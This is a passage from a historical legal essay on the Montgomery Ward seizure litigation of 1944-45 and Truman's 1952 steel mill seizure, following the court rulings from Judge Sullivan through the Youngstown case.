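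A more basic obstacle to suing the Board was that its orders were "at most, advisory", as the federal appeals court in Washington told a group of trucking companies the same year. Nobody could bring a legal proceeding against an employer based on a Board order alone, so the order did the employer no harm that a court could undo. The Supreme Court declined to hear the trucking companies' appeal.

Montgomery Ward argued in its December statement that if the Board's orders were only advice, a company that ignored them was defying no command, and no official had the right to punish it. The government replied that it was not punishing anyone. Biddle agreed, according to Preis, that the orders were recommendations, and defended the seizures as a way to stop strikes.

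Both positions were correct within their limits, but together they put the company at a disadvantage. It could not challenge an order when the Board issued it, because the order was not binding. If it ignored the order, its workers might strike, and the president could then seize its stores and impose the terms it had refused. The company had no real opportunity to test the Board's terms in court until after soldiers had entered the building.

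### Sullivan rules that selling is not "production"

On December 28, 1944, the day Byron arrived, the government sued Montgomery Ward and sixteen of its officers in the federal court in Chicago. It asked Judge Sullivan to declare its possession lawful and to forbid the officers from interfering. On January 27, 1945, Sullivan ruled against the government on every point.

Sullivan began with section 3 of the War Labor Disputes Act. He thought the Act constitutional but held that it did not reach "a retail establishment engaged solely in distribution". The government argued that "production" included making goods available to people. Sullivan consulted dictionaries and found none that defined production to include distribution.

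The government had also cited cases in which courts read war statutes broadly. In one, a court held that a law allowing the government to take land for shipyard workers' housing and other "necessary or convenient facilities" covered an electric railway terminal. Sullivan replied that these cases would help the government if Congress had allowed the president to seize any business whose operation was useful to the war. But he said Congress had allowed the seizure only of plants equipped to make useful things, and a shop that sold tractors was not equipped to make them.

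Sullivan found further support in the Act's structure. Section 8, which required thirty days' notice before a strike, used broader language about disputes that threatened war production. He could not believe that Congress had drafted the notice rules carefully but left the most severe part of the law to guesswork. He also quoted *Ex parte Endo*, a case about the wartime detention of a Japanese American woman that the Supreme Court had decided only weeks before. The Court had told judges to assume that wartime lawmakers meant to restrain citizens no more than their words "clearly and unmistakably indicated".

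Montgomery Ward's factories made less than 2 percent of the products it sold, and Roosevelt had left all of them out of the order. Since section 3 referred to seizing a particular "plant, mine, or facility", it made sense to ask what went on in each seized building.

### When a president may seize property without a statute

Sullivan then turned to Biddle's second ground, that the Constitution alone authorized the seizure. He wrote that a president might have inherent power to take property without a statute when the danger was so great that waiting for Congress to act would put the nation's safety at risk. His examples were Lincoln's seizure of railroads and telegraph lines in 1861 and Roosevelt's seizure of the coal mines in 1943.

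But Sullivan thought this power was narrow away from the fighting. He relied on two old Supreme Court cases. In *Mitchell v. Harmony*, an officer in the Mexican War had seized the wagons and goods of a trader who was following the army, and the trader won damages. In *United States v. Russell*, the Union army had used three privately owned steamers. In both cases the Court said that the public danger had to be immediate. Montgomery Ward's stores were far from any battlefield, and as far as Sullivan knew, the armed forces had the supplies they needed. The government feared only that a labor dispute might some day stop the company from delivering something useful, which he did not consider an emergency of that kind.

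Sullivan's example of the coal mines is hard to reconcile with the rest of his reasoning. Pennsylvania was as far from the fighting as Chicago, and Congress was in session for much of the coal dispute. Coal was presumably different because war industry would have begun to stop within weeks without it. On that reading, his ruling protected a department store well but would have protected a steel mill much less.

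He reached his decision "with considerable reluctance" and ended by urging employers and unions to follow the Board's recommendations for the rest of the war, even though no law required them to. If they would not, he wrote, only Congress could compel them.

### The Army loses and stays

Montgomery Ward had won completely, but it did not get its stores back, because the government said at once that it would appeal and Sullivan suspended his judgment in the meantime. *U.S. Will Appeal Adverse Montgomery Ward* (1945), an Associated Press report printed in The Michigan Daily, described the reactions to the ruling. Avery called it "a great day for labor", and the union's president, Samuel Wolchok, answered, "Woe to labor if Avery becomes its champion." Byron announced that the Army would carry on as before. Davis warned that the whole system of settling wartime disputes would collapse unless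 a higher court reversed the ruling or Congress gave the Board's orders legal force.

So many investors wanted the company's shares that the New York Stock Exchange held up trading in them for 25 minutes. The shares closed up $2.75 at $52.87, a gain of about 5 percent. The buyers presumably cared about what the ruling meant for the whole company, since the Army still had its sixteen properties. The court had ruled the Army's possession unauthorized, but the Army kept the properties throughout the more than four months that the judgment stood.

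The stay suspended Sullivan's judgment, so the Army could remain in the stores. But it did not grant the injunction against the company's officers that Sullivan had refused, so the Army had no court order from him requiring Avery's managers to cooperate.

The government tried to save time by going straight to the Supreme Court. On March 12 the justices declined to hear the case because the appeals court had not yet ruled.

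### The Seventh Circuit reverses by two to one

The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, decided for the government on June 8, 1945. Evans (1945) wrote the opinion in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co.* and described a company much more involved in the war than the one in Sullivan's account. It sold farmers $35 million worth of machinery and equipment a year and had contracts worth $1,215,000 to supply clothing for liberated countries. It had also filed 35,466 applications for priority goods, stating that it needed them for the war effort.

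Evans also stressed how rare this kind of defiance was. The Board and its regional branches had handled about 362,000 disputes and voluntary wage cases by October 1944, and the Board had sent only 31 to the president. The low number made one stubborn company look like a small threat to the Board's system, which helped the company, but it also gave weight to Davis's warning about what a win for that company would do.

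Waxman and Weitzman explain that the majority held that "production" in section 3 included handling and transporting goods, which Montgomery Ward did. The Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and hours, gave this reading some support, since it defined "produced" to include goods "handled, or in any other manner worked on". As Evans pointed out, the War Labor Disputes Act required the Board to follow that law in its decisions.

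Sullivan nevertheless had the stronger argument about the statute's wording. Congress had written a special definition into the wage law because people do not ordinarily call handling goods producing them, and it put no such definition in section 3. If handling is enough, every warehouse and shop is equipped for production, and the list of manufacture, production and mining excludes very little. The majority had the stronger argument about the statute's purpose. Congress had passed the Act to keep strikes from damaging the war effort, and a strike at a distributor could do that as surely as one at a factory.

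Because the majority found that a statute covered the seizure, it did not have to decide whether Roosevelt could have acted without one. It did cite, with apparent approval, earlier Supreme Court cases that favored emergency powers. Those citations hinted at the judges' views but had no legal force.

### The return at 11:59 p.m. and the end of the case

Montgomery Ward asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, and the government's reply was due on October 19, 1945. The government returned the properties at 11:59 p.m. on October 18. McCoach had made his friendly visit to Avery's office that afternoon, so he was presumably giving advance notice of the transfer.

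The fighting had ended in August, leaving little reason to keep soldiers in department stores, but the law allowed the government to keep operating plants it had already seized until the middle of 1947. The government most likely left that night so that it could tell the Court the next day that there was nothing left to decide.

It is less clear why the government would have wanted that, since it had won in the court below. Waxman and Weitzman think it would probably have won again in the Supreme Court on the wording of the statute. They may be right, but *Endo* suggested that the justices might read the Act as narrowly as Sullivan had, and the Court might also have said something unfavorable about inherent power. With the war over, the government had little to gain by taking that risk.

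Federal courts decide only live disputes, so once a dispute has ended, the case is moot and a court will not rule on it, even to guide future cases. When a case becomes moot on its way to the Supreme Court, the justices usually vacate, or cancel, the lower court's decision so that it does not bind a party who lost the chance to appeal. The Court did this on November 5 in *Montgomery Ward & Co., Inc. v. U.S.* (1945). In a single short order, it agreed to take the case, vacated the Seventh Circuit's judgment and sent the suit back to the district court for dismissal.

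The government thereby lost its ruling that a retailer engages in production, but the order did not restore Sullivan's judgment in favor of Montgomery Ward. The government's complaint was dismissed, as Sullivan had wanted, but for a reason unrelated to whether the seizure was lawful.

The government had now ended two Montgomery Ward cases by returning the property, one before any judge had ruled and the other before the Supreme Court could. A company fighting a seizure in court can't prevent this, because getting its property back is what it wants and usually ends the lawsuit. Avery recovered his stores and kept his anti-union policy, but he never got the judgment he had sought for years, that the president had no right to give him orders.

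Later judges could still draw on the opinions. In 1949 the Supreme Court cited the Seventh Circuit's decision to illustrate "the dire consequences" of violating a Board order, while noting that it had vacated the judgment. The argument about "production" stopped mattering once the seizure power in section 3 expired, but it was still unsettled whether a president could seize a business without a statute. In Montgomery Ward's case, only Sullivan had answered that question, and his answer was not binding when Truman's lawyers made the same argument in 1952.

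## April 1952: steel executives run their own mills for the government, under protest

The steel seizure began with a contract renewal. The companies' agreements with the United Steelworkers of America, a CIO union, ran out on December 31, 1951. U.S. Steel, the largest producer, later gave the courts a *Chronology of Labor Dispute Between the United States Steel Company and the United Steelworkers of America* (Lohrentz, 1952). The union's own lawyer said it had made "literally 100 contract proposals". When bargaining stalled, Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which reviewed pay under the Korean War's wage and price controls, and asked both sides to keep the mills running. The union postponed its strike several times while the Board worked.

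On March 20, 1952, the Board recommended a raise of 12½ cents an hour backdated to January 1, another 2½ cents in July and a final 2½ cents in January 1953. It also recommended six paid holidays, longer vacations, extra pay for Sunday work and a union shop, under which every worker would have to join the union. The recommendations were not binding. The union indicated the next day that it would accept them, but the companies said they could not afford the terms unless the government let them charge more for steel.

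The companies wanted about $12 more a ton. Truman said the Board's terms would cost them only $4 or $5. The two sides were counting different costs, as an affidavit filed with the chronology shows. In it John Stephens, U.S. Steel's vice president for industrial relations, estimated that a ton of steel took about twenty hours of labor and that the Board's terms would add an average of 20.9 cents an hour in 1952, or $4.18 a ton, which is close to Truman's figure. By 1953, with every recommendation in force, the cost would rise to about 30 cents an hour, or $6 a ton. Stephens then doubled the $6 to $12 because U.S. Steel's bills from its suppliers had always risen along with its wages.

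The doubling is the weak part of the companies' case. Wages and suppliers' bills rose together from 1947 to 1951, but so did most prices, so the pattern does not show that a raise for steelworkers would push up the price of everything a steel company bought. Truman's figures also had a weakness, because he told the public that the companies made $19.50 a ton without mentioning that this was before tax. A price control law already entitled the companies to an increase of nearly $3 a ton, and Truman's price officials refused to go higher. By April the companies were therefore arguing with the government about prices as much as with the union about wages.

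### Why Truman chose seizure over Taft-Hartley

The union called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. Truman announced the seizure in a broadcast at 10:30 p.m. on April 8 (Truman Library, 1952). He said the country had no stockpile of the steel it needed for defense, and that a shutdown would soon stop the production of shells and bombs for Korea.

Truman gave two reasons for not using the Taft-Hartley Act. He could not have sought an injunction until a board of inquiry had reported, and he expected the mills to be shut for a week or two in the meantime. He also pointed out that the union had already put off its strike for 99 days, longer than the 80 the Act could have required.

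The first reason was sound on the night of April 8, but Truman had known since late March that the companies were resisting the Board's terms. If he had appointed a board of inquiry then, it could probably have reported before the strike date. The second reason was an argument about fairness, since the Act did not exempt a union that had already waited. Truman expanded on it in his April 9 message to Congress (Truman Library, 1952), where he objected to making steelworkers work "for another long period, without a contract".

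That objection was probably the more important one. A Taft-Hartley injunction would have restrained only the union, which had accepted the Board's terms. Seizure let the government put pressure on the companies, which had not accepted them. Truman also had political reasons to avoid the Act, which he had vetoed in 1947 and which unions detested. The union's lawyers later argued in the Supreme Court that not using the Act did not reduce his power to seize the mills (Goldberg, Harris and colleagues (1952), in *Brief for the United Steelworkers of America, CIO as Amicus Curiae*).

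Truman told Congress that government operation of the mills was "thoroughly distasteful" to him and invited lawmakers to set terms for it or choose another course, but they did neither.

### Executive Order 10340

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952) reproduces the order Truman signed on April 8. After a preamble about Korea, the atomic energy program and the coming strike, Truman invoked the Constitution and laws in general, without naming a statute. Seven sections followed:

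1. Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, was to take possession of whatever property of the listed companies he thought national defense required, and to run it or arrange for others to run it.
2. He could act through any public agency or private person he chose.
3. He was to set the terms of employment in the seized plants. Workers kept their right to organize and bargain, provided they did not interfere with operations.
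4. Managements were to continue their work, including collecting and spending money in their companies' names, unless he provided otherwise.
5. The companies kept their existing rights and obligations and could go on paying dividends and interest, again unless he directed otherwise.
6. He was to return a plant once he judged that defense no longer required holding it and had reason to believe it would run effectively afterward.
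7. He could issue regulations and delegate his powers.

The attached list named about 85 companies and subsidiaries, from U.S. Steel to a small Pennsylvania firm whose president, Hector Boiardi, was known mainly for his canned spaghetti.

Sections 4 and 5 of Truman's order let the owners keep nearly everything they had before the seizure, for as long as Commerce Secretary Sawyer allowed it. Section 3 took away their control over the terms of employment, which were the subject of the dispute, and let Sawyer set new terms himself. During the war, such a change had required action by both the War Labor Board and the president.

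### Company presidents become operating managers

Sawyer wired the president of each company that the government was taking possession of its properties at midnight, except for certain railroads and all coal and metal mines. He called on each president "as a loyal and patriotic citizen" to serve as operating manager for the United States. The telegram included the wording of a reply for the president to wire back.

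Sawyer's brief instructions required the new operating managers to fly the flag, post a notice of the seizure, tell their employees about it, and otherwise produce and sell steel as before. They also had to record the period of government operation separately in their books. Sewell Avery had refused to let government bookkeepers do much the same thing at Montgomery Ward, but Sawyer gave the job to the steel companies' own accountants.

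Sawyer formalized the arrangement the same day in Order No. 1. He designated each president as operating manager "until further notice", under his supervision, and declared that all managers, officers and employees were now serving the government. He also forbade anyone to interfere with government operation of the plants.

It is not clear what an executive would have risked by refusing. Order No. 1 named no penalty for interference, and the section of the War Labor Disputes Act that had made interference a crime was no longer in force. Youngstown Sheet & Tube and Bethlehem Steel nevertheless complained in court that their officers faced the threat of criminal penalties if they resisted the seizure.

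The companies obeyed but objected. Benjamin Fairless, president of U.S. Steel, wired back, "Although under protest I shall act in that capacity". He added that neither he nor the company was acquiescing in the seizure "in any respect whatever", and that they would soon go to court. Youngstown, Bethlehem, Republic Steel and Jones & Laughlin all sued on April 9.

At least one company had prepared for this. Walter Watson, a Youngstown vice president, swore an affidavit on April 8 saying that the government had seized the company's plants, although the seizure did not take effect until midnight. Youngstown's complaint also has blanks where the number and date of Truman's order should be. Its lawyers seem to have written most of the case before they saw the order.

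This arrangement kept the companies' own people in control of the cash, the customers and the trade secrets. The presidents' written protests also made it hard for the government to claim later that they had agreed to the seizure. But their cooperation let the government's lawyers argue in court that, because management still controlled the mills, the companies could not show the irreparable harm needed for an injunction.

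### E. J. Lavino and Company asks for its plants back

E. J. Lavino and Company, a small Philadelphia firm, tried to persuade Sawyer to release it from the seizure. It had two plants that produced ferromanganese, an alloy used in steelmaking, and one that produced refractories, the heat-resistant materials that line furnaces, but it did not make steel. The workers at all three plants belonged to the Steelworkers, but the company bargained with them separately and usually waited until the steel companies had settled.

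On April 4 the president of the union local at the refractories plant posted a notice telling workers that a steel strike would not involve them, according to the *Affidavit* of Andrew Leith (1952), a Lavino vice president. Three days later the company received letters from the union's national president, Philip Murray, calling strikes at all three plants.

Edwin Lavino, the company's president, never received Sawyer's original telegram. On April 10 he got a confirmation copy addressed to the president of an unnamed "Steel Company". He replied the same day, accepted his appointment as operating manager of the three plants, and reported that the flag was flying and the notice was up. He also wrote that the plants had no labor dispute, that the company did not produce steel, and that "our compliance is without prejudice to our rights".

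Sawyer answered on April 12 by releasing all the company's other properties. Two days later Lavino sent a much longer message, asking Sawyer to return the three plants and relieve him of his appointment as operating manager. He received no answer, and on April 18 the company sued.

Sawyer explained his decision to keep the plants in an affidavit on April 23. He said Truman had referred a dispute between Lavino and the union to the Wage Stabilization Board on December 29, which Lavino had denied in its letter. He also said he had considered statements from both sides and concluded that returning the plants would lead to strikes.

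Edwin Lavino's polite letter got some properties released within two days, but only those that had no Steelworkers and were in no danger of a strike. Sawyer wanted the other three plants to keep running, which the company could not promise while the union was threatening to strike. The union could therefore keep a plant in government hands by making a believable strike threat.

### Clarence Randall answers Truman

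On the evening of April 9 Clarence Randall, the president of Inland Steel, replied to Truman for the industry on national radio and television. He accused Truman of seizing the mills to repay a political debt to the CIO, which Murray also headed. Randall was on Sawyer's list of operating managers, so the government had put him in charge of Inland's mills on its behalf less than a day before he gave the speech.

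The companies also jointly bought full-page newspaper advertisements, under the name "Steel Companies in the Wage Case", while the government nominally possessed their plants and funds. Avery had advertised against the government in 1942, but alone and before any seizure. Truman's order made the steel companies' campaign easy, because it let them keep spending money on ordinary corporate purposes and did not address what their executives could say in public.

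Randall, a respectable executive, defended private property on television. The steel companies could seek the sympathy Avery had won in 1944, when soldiers carried him out of his office, while their own executives kept working.

### What changed inside the mills

The seizure's most important effect was to keep the mills running. The companies had begun cooling their furnaces to prepare for the strike, and Truman told management and labor that they now had a clear duty to heat them up again. Apart from the flags, the notices and the separate books, a steelworker would have noticed little difference, because he had the same foreman and the same wage.

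In Washington, Sawyer set up an organization to supervise the industry, but its staff could not have run the mills themselves. Under the April 11 order that created it, which Stephens quoted, a comptroller would collect financial reports, a production division would track how much steel the mills were making for defense, and a compliance division would check that the companies followed Sawyer's orders. The department's solicitor would handle the legal work, and a liaison officer would deal with the plant managers.

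The companies mostly described harm that this arrangement might cause. Watson warned that government agents might reveal trade secrets to competitors, damage relations with customers or give harmful orders because they did not understand steelmaking. Lewis Parsons, a U.S. Steel vice president, complained that he and his colleagues could no longer make decisions on their own responsibility, because Sawyer might overrule any decision they made. But neither man named an order from Sawyer that had changed what the mills made or whom they sold it to.

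Parsons still had a point, because a manager who expects someone to review his decisions may put off a long-term contract or a new plant even if the review never comes. U.S. Steel was then building a large new works in Pennsylvania. But that kind of harm takes time to appear, and the managers had been under Sawyer's authority for only two weeks when Parsons signed his affidavit.

Watson's warning about inexperienced officials also showed how much the government needed the executives. Putting Army officers in charge, as the government did at Montgomery Ward, would have been far harder across most of the steel industry, because a badly run furnace can be ruined. The steel presidents probably had more power to obstruct a seizure than Avery did, but they chose not to use it because a production failure during a war would have been a public disaster for them, and they expected to win in court.

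### The raise Sawyer planned

The executives mainly feared that Sawyer would use section 3 to give the union its raise. On April 12 he said he would do nothing about wages while John Steelman, the acting defense mobilization director, was trying to get the two sides to settle. Steelman gave up on April 15, and Sawyer announced that he would now consider the terms of employment "promptly but not precipitately".

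On April 18 he met each side and proposed one last joint meeting. The companies first wanted to know what price increase the government would allow if they settled, and he could not get them an answer that day. He then said he would take up wages the following Monday or Tuesday. On Sunday, April 20, he said on the television program *Meet the Press*, "There will certainly be some wage increases granted."

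The companies had good reason to take him seriously. R. E. McMath, a Bethlehem vice president, recalled that the Secretary of the Interior signed a contract with the miners' union a week after Truman seized the soft-coal mines in May 1946. McMath said the owners had to accept that contract to get their mines back.

They also argued that they could never undo a raise. U.S. Steel had not made a general wage cut in fifteen years, and Stephens thought that trying to cut wages after the seizure would cause a strike or lasting resentment. He also said that a company negotiated a contract as a package, conceding pay in return for gains on other issues, such as its right to direct the work. If Sawyer gave the workers their raise first, the company would have nothing left to trade for the rest. This was the companies' best evidence of irreparable harm, because money paid later could not restore a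 lost bargaining position.

The court record contradicts some later accounts that say Sawyer granted the increase. Company officials still described the raise as a threat in affidavits they signed on April 23, after the Monday and Tuesday he had named. On April 25 the government's lawyer could not tell the court how large it would be. Lavino's payroll for the period ending April 13 still shows the wage rates of December 1950, but this is weaker evidence because Sawyer had not yet begun to consider the question.

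Sawyer had little opportunity to change wages after that. On April 29 a district judge ruled against the seizure. An appeals court suspended that ruling the next day, and on May 1 it refused the companies' request to attach a condition protecting them in the meantime, which left Sawyer free to change wages for about two more days. On May 3 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and barred him from changing any terms of employment unless the companies and the union both agreed. He never got another chance, so the steelworkers worked through the whole seizure at their old rates.

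### The workers stay, walk out and return

Murray called off the strike when Truman announced the seizure. The workers stayed on the job without a contract or a raise, under the same managers they had been ready to strike against. They had a practical reason to stay, since Sawyer could give them the Board's terms and had said publicly that he would give them at least part of what they wanted.

The steelworkers stayed on the job until the district judge ruled against the seizure on April 29. Murray then called the strike at once, and some 600,000 of them began walking out. This supported Sawyer's judgment in the Lavino case that returning a plant would cause a strike. The appeals court's stay on April 30 kept the mills in government hands, but the workers returned only after Truman personally asked Murray to end the walkout and Murray agreed on May 2.

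No statute required the steelworkers to go back, so Truman had to rely on persuasion, as the government had during the war. His request worked partly because the union still hoped for a government-ordered raise. The Supreme Court ended that hope the next day, but the steelworkers stayed at work for another month. They walked out again on June 2, when the Court ruled the seizure unlawful.

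## The steel companies' lawsuit, from the first hearing to the Supreme Court

Youngstown Sheet & Tube went to court before the government had taken possession of its mills. At about 11:30 p.m. on April 8, an hour after Truman's broadcast, two of its lawyers went to the Washington home of a federal judge, Walter Bastian. They asked for a temporary restraining order, which preserves the existing situation for a few days until a court can hear both sides fully. Bastian set a hearing for the next morning instead.

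The lawyers sued Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, rather than Truman. Just after the Civil War, in *Mississippi v. Johnson*, the Supreme Court had refused to let Mississippi sue President Andrew Johnson to stop him from enforcing a law. But judges had long treated an official who exceeded his legal powers as an ordinary wrongdoer, and they could order him to stop. Youngstown, Republic and U.S. Steel each filed two suits, one against Sawyer as an individual, which gave him twenty days to answer, and one against him as Secretary, which gave him sixty.

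### April 9: Judge Holtzoff refuses a temporary order

John Wilson, one of Youngstown's lawyers, told Judge Alexander Holtzoff that Sawyer might sign a contract with the union within days. The government could then make the companies accept that contract as a condition of getting their mills back, as it had done with the coal mines. Wilson compared the companies to a man whose neighbor has started hacking at his tree, and who should not have to wait for it to fall. Holtzoff answered that what the government might do later was no reason to grant an injunction now.

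Holtzoff was just as doubtful about the trade secrets argument. Wilson said that government agents now controlled the company's confidential files. Holtzoff asked how that could be, since Sawyer had made the company's president the operating manager. Wilson replied that Sawyer might send in somebody else tomorrow, but conceded that he knew the judge would tell him to wait until that happened. Sawyer's decision to keep the executives in their jobs was already weakening their companies' case less than twelve hours into the seizure.

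Holtzoff refused to issue the order that day. He thought the balance of harm favored the government, and he left the legality of the seizure for a later hearing.

On April 10 the companies proposed an immediate trial to Judge David Pine, who now had the case. The government's lawyer, Assistant Attorney General Holmes Baldridge, said he did not want to be "rushed into an early trial". Two weeks later, after Sawyer announced that he would take up wages, the companies returned and asked for preliminary injunctions, which would last until a trial.

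### Harm that money could not repair

To get a preliminary injunction, the companies had to show irreparable harm. Their claims mainly concerned wages, trade secrets and their bargaining position with the union.

The cost of a raise could be calculated, but it would have been difficult to find anyone to repay it. U.S. Steel's lawyer, Theodore Kiendl, said the Wage Stabilization Board's terms would cost his company about $100 million in 1952 and $140 million in 1953. In an affidavit included in the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of record, Herman Spoerer, Youngstown's director of industrial relations, swore that his company could never recover the money from its workers and that Sawyer personally was not rich enough to pay a judgment of that size.

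Baldridge argued that the companies could sue the government for compensation under the Fifth Amendment. Pine asked whether such a claim assumed that the taking was legal, and Baldridge agreed that it did. He suggested that owners could sue for an illegal taking under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the companies disputed that. Baldridge was therefore asking Pine to let the seizure stand because the companies could get compensation, even though their surest route to compensation required the seizure to be lawful, which they denied.

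The argument about bargaining was harder to answer. Spoerer, like John Stephens of U.S. Steel, warned that the union would collect Sawyer's raise and keep all its other demands, and no court could put a dollar value on that. E. J. Lavino and Company also complained that some of its competitors dealt with other unions whose contracts had not expired, so a government raise would increase Lavino's costs but not theirs.

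The trade secrets claim remained as weak as Holtzoff had found it, because the companies could not identify any secret the government had taken.

Youngstown's lawyers also stated in a short paragraph of their complaint that the company had received no government order under section 18 of the Selective Service Act. If so, Youngstown could not have disobeyed one, and Truman could not use section 18 to justify the seizure after the fact. The government never tried to do so.

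### April 24: U.S. Steel asks for less than the others

Kiendl surprised Pine at the start of the hearing by asking for only part of what U.S. Steel had requested in writing. Kiendl wanted an order that would stop Sawyer from changing wages or other terms of employment but let him keep the mills until a trial.

Pine said he was astonished that Kiendl was asking him to find the seizure illegal and then let it continue. The other companies did not support this request. Bruce Bromley, for Bethlehem, said his client wanted "the whole hog", and the lawyers for Republic, Jones & Laughlin and Youngstown agreed with him.

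Kiendl's request still made good commercial sense. If Pine returned the mills, the union would probably strike, but if he only froze wages, the mills would keep running at the old wage rates. Baldridge complained that U.S. Steel wanted to avoid both the strike and the raise and still claim damages for the seizure. He said the company could then "sit tight" indefinitely while the dispute stayed "on dead center". When Pine asked why U.S. Steel was in court if it was so comfortable, Baldridge said he thought it was a game. That was a poor answer, but he was right about the company's incentives, and the Supreme Court's order nine days later would test his point.

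Bromley said that once Pine returned the mills, Truman could immediately use the Taft-Hartley Act to address the danger of a strike. In his view, an injunction against the seizure would still leave the government with the tool Congress had given it.

### Baldridge claims unlimited power

Baldridge conceded that no statute authorized the seizure. He argued that the clauses in Article II of the Constitution on executive power, command of the armed forces and faithful execution of the laws gave the president power to do whatever a national emergency required, in peace or war.

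Near the end of the first day, Pine asked whether that power was unlimited if the emergency was great enough. "I suppose if you carry it to its logical conclusion, that is true," Baldridge replied. He named two limits, the ballot box and impeachment. He also agreed that the president alone decided whether an emergency existed and that no court could review the decision.

Earlier that afternoon, Pine had asked what a court could do if Truman told Sawyer to have Baldridge arrested and executed in the morning. Baldridge said he would have a remedy if a statute protected him, but could not think of one. Pine reminded him of the Fifth Amendment and gave him the night to think it over.

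Baldridge cited *Ex parte Merryman*, an 1861 case in which Chief Justice Roger Taney lacked the soldiers to make the army release a prisoner. The lawyer for Armco Steel pointed out that this was a poor precedent for Baldridge, because Taney had ruled that President Lincoln was acting illegally. When Pine asked about a president who seized Baldridge's own house, Baldridge said he would rather not answer so extreme a case. But he added that the Constitution limited the powers of Congress and the courts and did not limit the president's in the same way.

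Pine wanted a decision in which a court had approved a seizure that no statute authorized, but Baldridge mostly had examples of seizures that nobody had challenged. Pine remarked that a thief who takes a wallet does not create a precedent for taking wallets. Baldridge cited the Pewee Coal Company's suit, but the company had never disputed that its seizure was legal.

On the second afternoon, Lavino's lawyer complained that Truman could not create a labor dispute where none existed. Judge Pine remarked that, according to the government, the president had unlimited powers, and the courtroom laughed.

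Baldridge tried to retreat before the hearing closed, saying that he needed to defend only this seizure in these circumstances. He repeated the point in a memorandum that reached Pine on April 29, but it was too late. He also could not explain away the earlier claim as a slip of the tongue, because he had already written in his brief that he could not see how Article II limited the president's power "to meet all emergencies".

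Baldridge could have argued more narrowly that a president may keep an industry running for a short time until Congress decides what to do. He could have based this argument on Truman's message to Congress, part of which he read aloud. In that message, sent within hours, Truman reported the seizure and invited Congress to choose another course. The three justices who later voted for Truman took roughly this narrower position.

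Baldridge also lost a chance for more time. He asked for a week to answer the companies' briefs, and Pine was willing to consider it if Sawyer would leave wages unchanged meanwhile, but Baldridge said he could not promise that. He then read out a letter of April 23 in which Sawyer asked Roger Putnam, the government's economic stabilization chief, to draft new terms of employment ready to issue. Baldridge meant the letter to show that the government was acting carefully and would consider prices as well as wages, but it also confirmed that the raise the companies feared was coming.

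### April 29: Pine rules the seizure illegal

Pine filed his opinion on April 29 and signed the injunctions the next day, so both dates appear in accounts of his ruling. He found that no clause of the Constitution, alone or read together with others, gave the president the power Baldridge claimed. He held that the president, like Congress, had only the powers the Constitution granted. Earlier seizures did not help Truman, he reasoned, because repeating an illegal act did not make it legal. Pine wrote that Baldridge's theory "spells a form of government alien to our constitutional government of limited powers".

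Judge Pine addressed irreparable harm in one sentence, saying that he found it as a fact and would not burden the opinion with details. The two days of argument had covered wages, secrets and bargaining, and the companies never learned which of these had persuaded him.

Pine still had to weigh the companies' injury against the damage a strike might do. He noted that nobody had yet used the Taft-Hartley Act, and wrote that even a strike "with all its awful results" would injure the public less than a court's timid acceptance of unlimited executive power. Baldridge's argument hurt the government most here, because it led Pine to compare the strike with the loss of constitutional government. If Baldridge had made a modest claim, a judge might have weighed a few weeks of seizure against a shortage of ammunition and left the mills with Sawyer.

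He refused U.S. Steel's request for an order that would only freeze wages, but let the company return to its original motion. It did so that evening and received the same injunction as the other companies.

Courts usually require the winner of a preliminary injunction to post a bond to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Baldridge called the possible damage "incalculable". Pine replied that the defendant was Sawyer, who stood to lose nothing personally, and set the bond at $100.

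### April 30: the appeals court suspends the ruling, 5–4

The steelworkers had already begun to walk out when Baldridge asked Pine to stay his order. Republic's lawyer pointed out that the union had called the strike before Pine signed anything, so a stay would not necessarily bring the men back. Pine refused. Baldridge went to the federal appeals court in Washington, where all nine judges heard him the same day and voted five to four to grant a stay. It would last until the afternoon of May 2. If anyone asked the Supreme Court to take the case by then, the stay would continue until the justices responded.

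The companies returned on May 1 with the fallback that Kiendl had proposed to Pine. If Sawyer was to keep the mills, they asked the court for a condition that he not change the terms of employment unless a company consented or reached its own contract with the union. The same five judges refused.

The next day, Edgerton, Prettyman and colleagues (1952) gave their reasons in *Sawyer v. United States Steel Co. And Nine Other Cases*, writing that there was "at least a serious question" whether Pine was right about the law. Defense officials had sworn that steel production was vital. The companies might "suffer monetary loss", but the government conceded it would have to pay for that. The four dissenters thought the government had shown nothing that justified a stay.

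The stay was reasonable as a temporary measure, since a few more days of seizure would harm the companies less than a shutdown might harm the army. But the majority treated the companies' injury as financial and did not discuss their lost bargaining position, which money could not restore. The majority was also generous to the government in relying on its concession, because Baldridge had struggled to explain what the companies could recover if the seizure was illegal.

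### May 3: the Supreme Court freezes wages

Both sides asked the Supreme Court on May 2 to take the case without waiting for a full appeal. The justices agreed the next day and set the argument for May 12. Their order, published as *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), also suspended Pine's injunctions until they decided the case. Justices Harold Burton and Felix Frankfurter would have let the appeals court hear it first, and Burton wrote that "the need for soundness in the result outweighs the need for speed".

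The justices granted the stay on the condition that Sawyer not change any term of employment unless the steel companies and the union both agreed. This condition was almost exactly what Kiendl had asked Pine for in April and what the appeals court had refused two days earlier.

Truman had called the steel executives and Philip Murray, the union's president, to the White House that same Saturday, and they were making progress toward a settlement. Both sides had reasons to compromise. The companies expected Sawyer to impose a raise at any moment, perhaps on worse terms than they could negotiate, and Murray could not be sure that the seizure would last long enough for his members to receive one. The talks collapsed when news of the order reached the meeting, because the companies no longer had to fear an imposed raise. They could now run their mills at the old wages, without a strike, while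 they waited for a ruling they expected to be in their favor.

The talks might have failed anyway, since the companies still wanted a larger price increase than the government would allow. But Baldridge had correctly warned Pine that a wage freeze would leave the companies with no reason to compromise. The justices had no neutral choice. Leaving Sawyer free to act would have let him give the union its raise before they decided whether the seizure was legal, but stopping him took away the government's only means of putting pressure on the companies.

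At the argument on May 12, John W. Davis, the Democratic candidate for president in 1924, opened for the companies, and Solicitor General Philip Perlman replaced Baldridge for the government. Perlman still claimed that Truman had inherent power, but did not rely on the special powers that come with a declared war.

### June 2: Black's opinion for the Court

The Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. In a short opinion for the Court, Justice Hugo Black first explained why the justices were deciding a constitutional question in a case that had never gone to trial. The government argued that the companies could sue for compensation later. Black doubted that they could if the seizure was unlawful, and added that government operation of a going business was bound to cause damage that nobody could measure. He therefore considered the question ready for decision.

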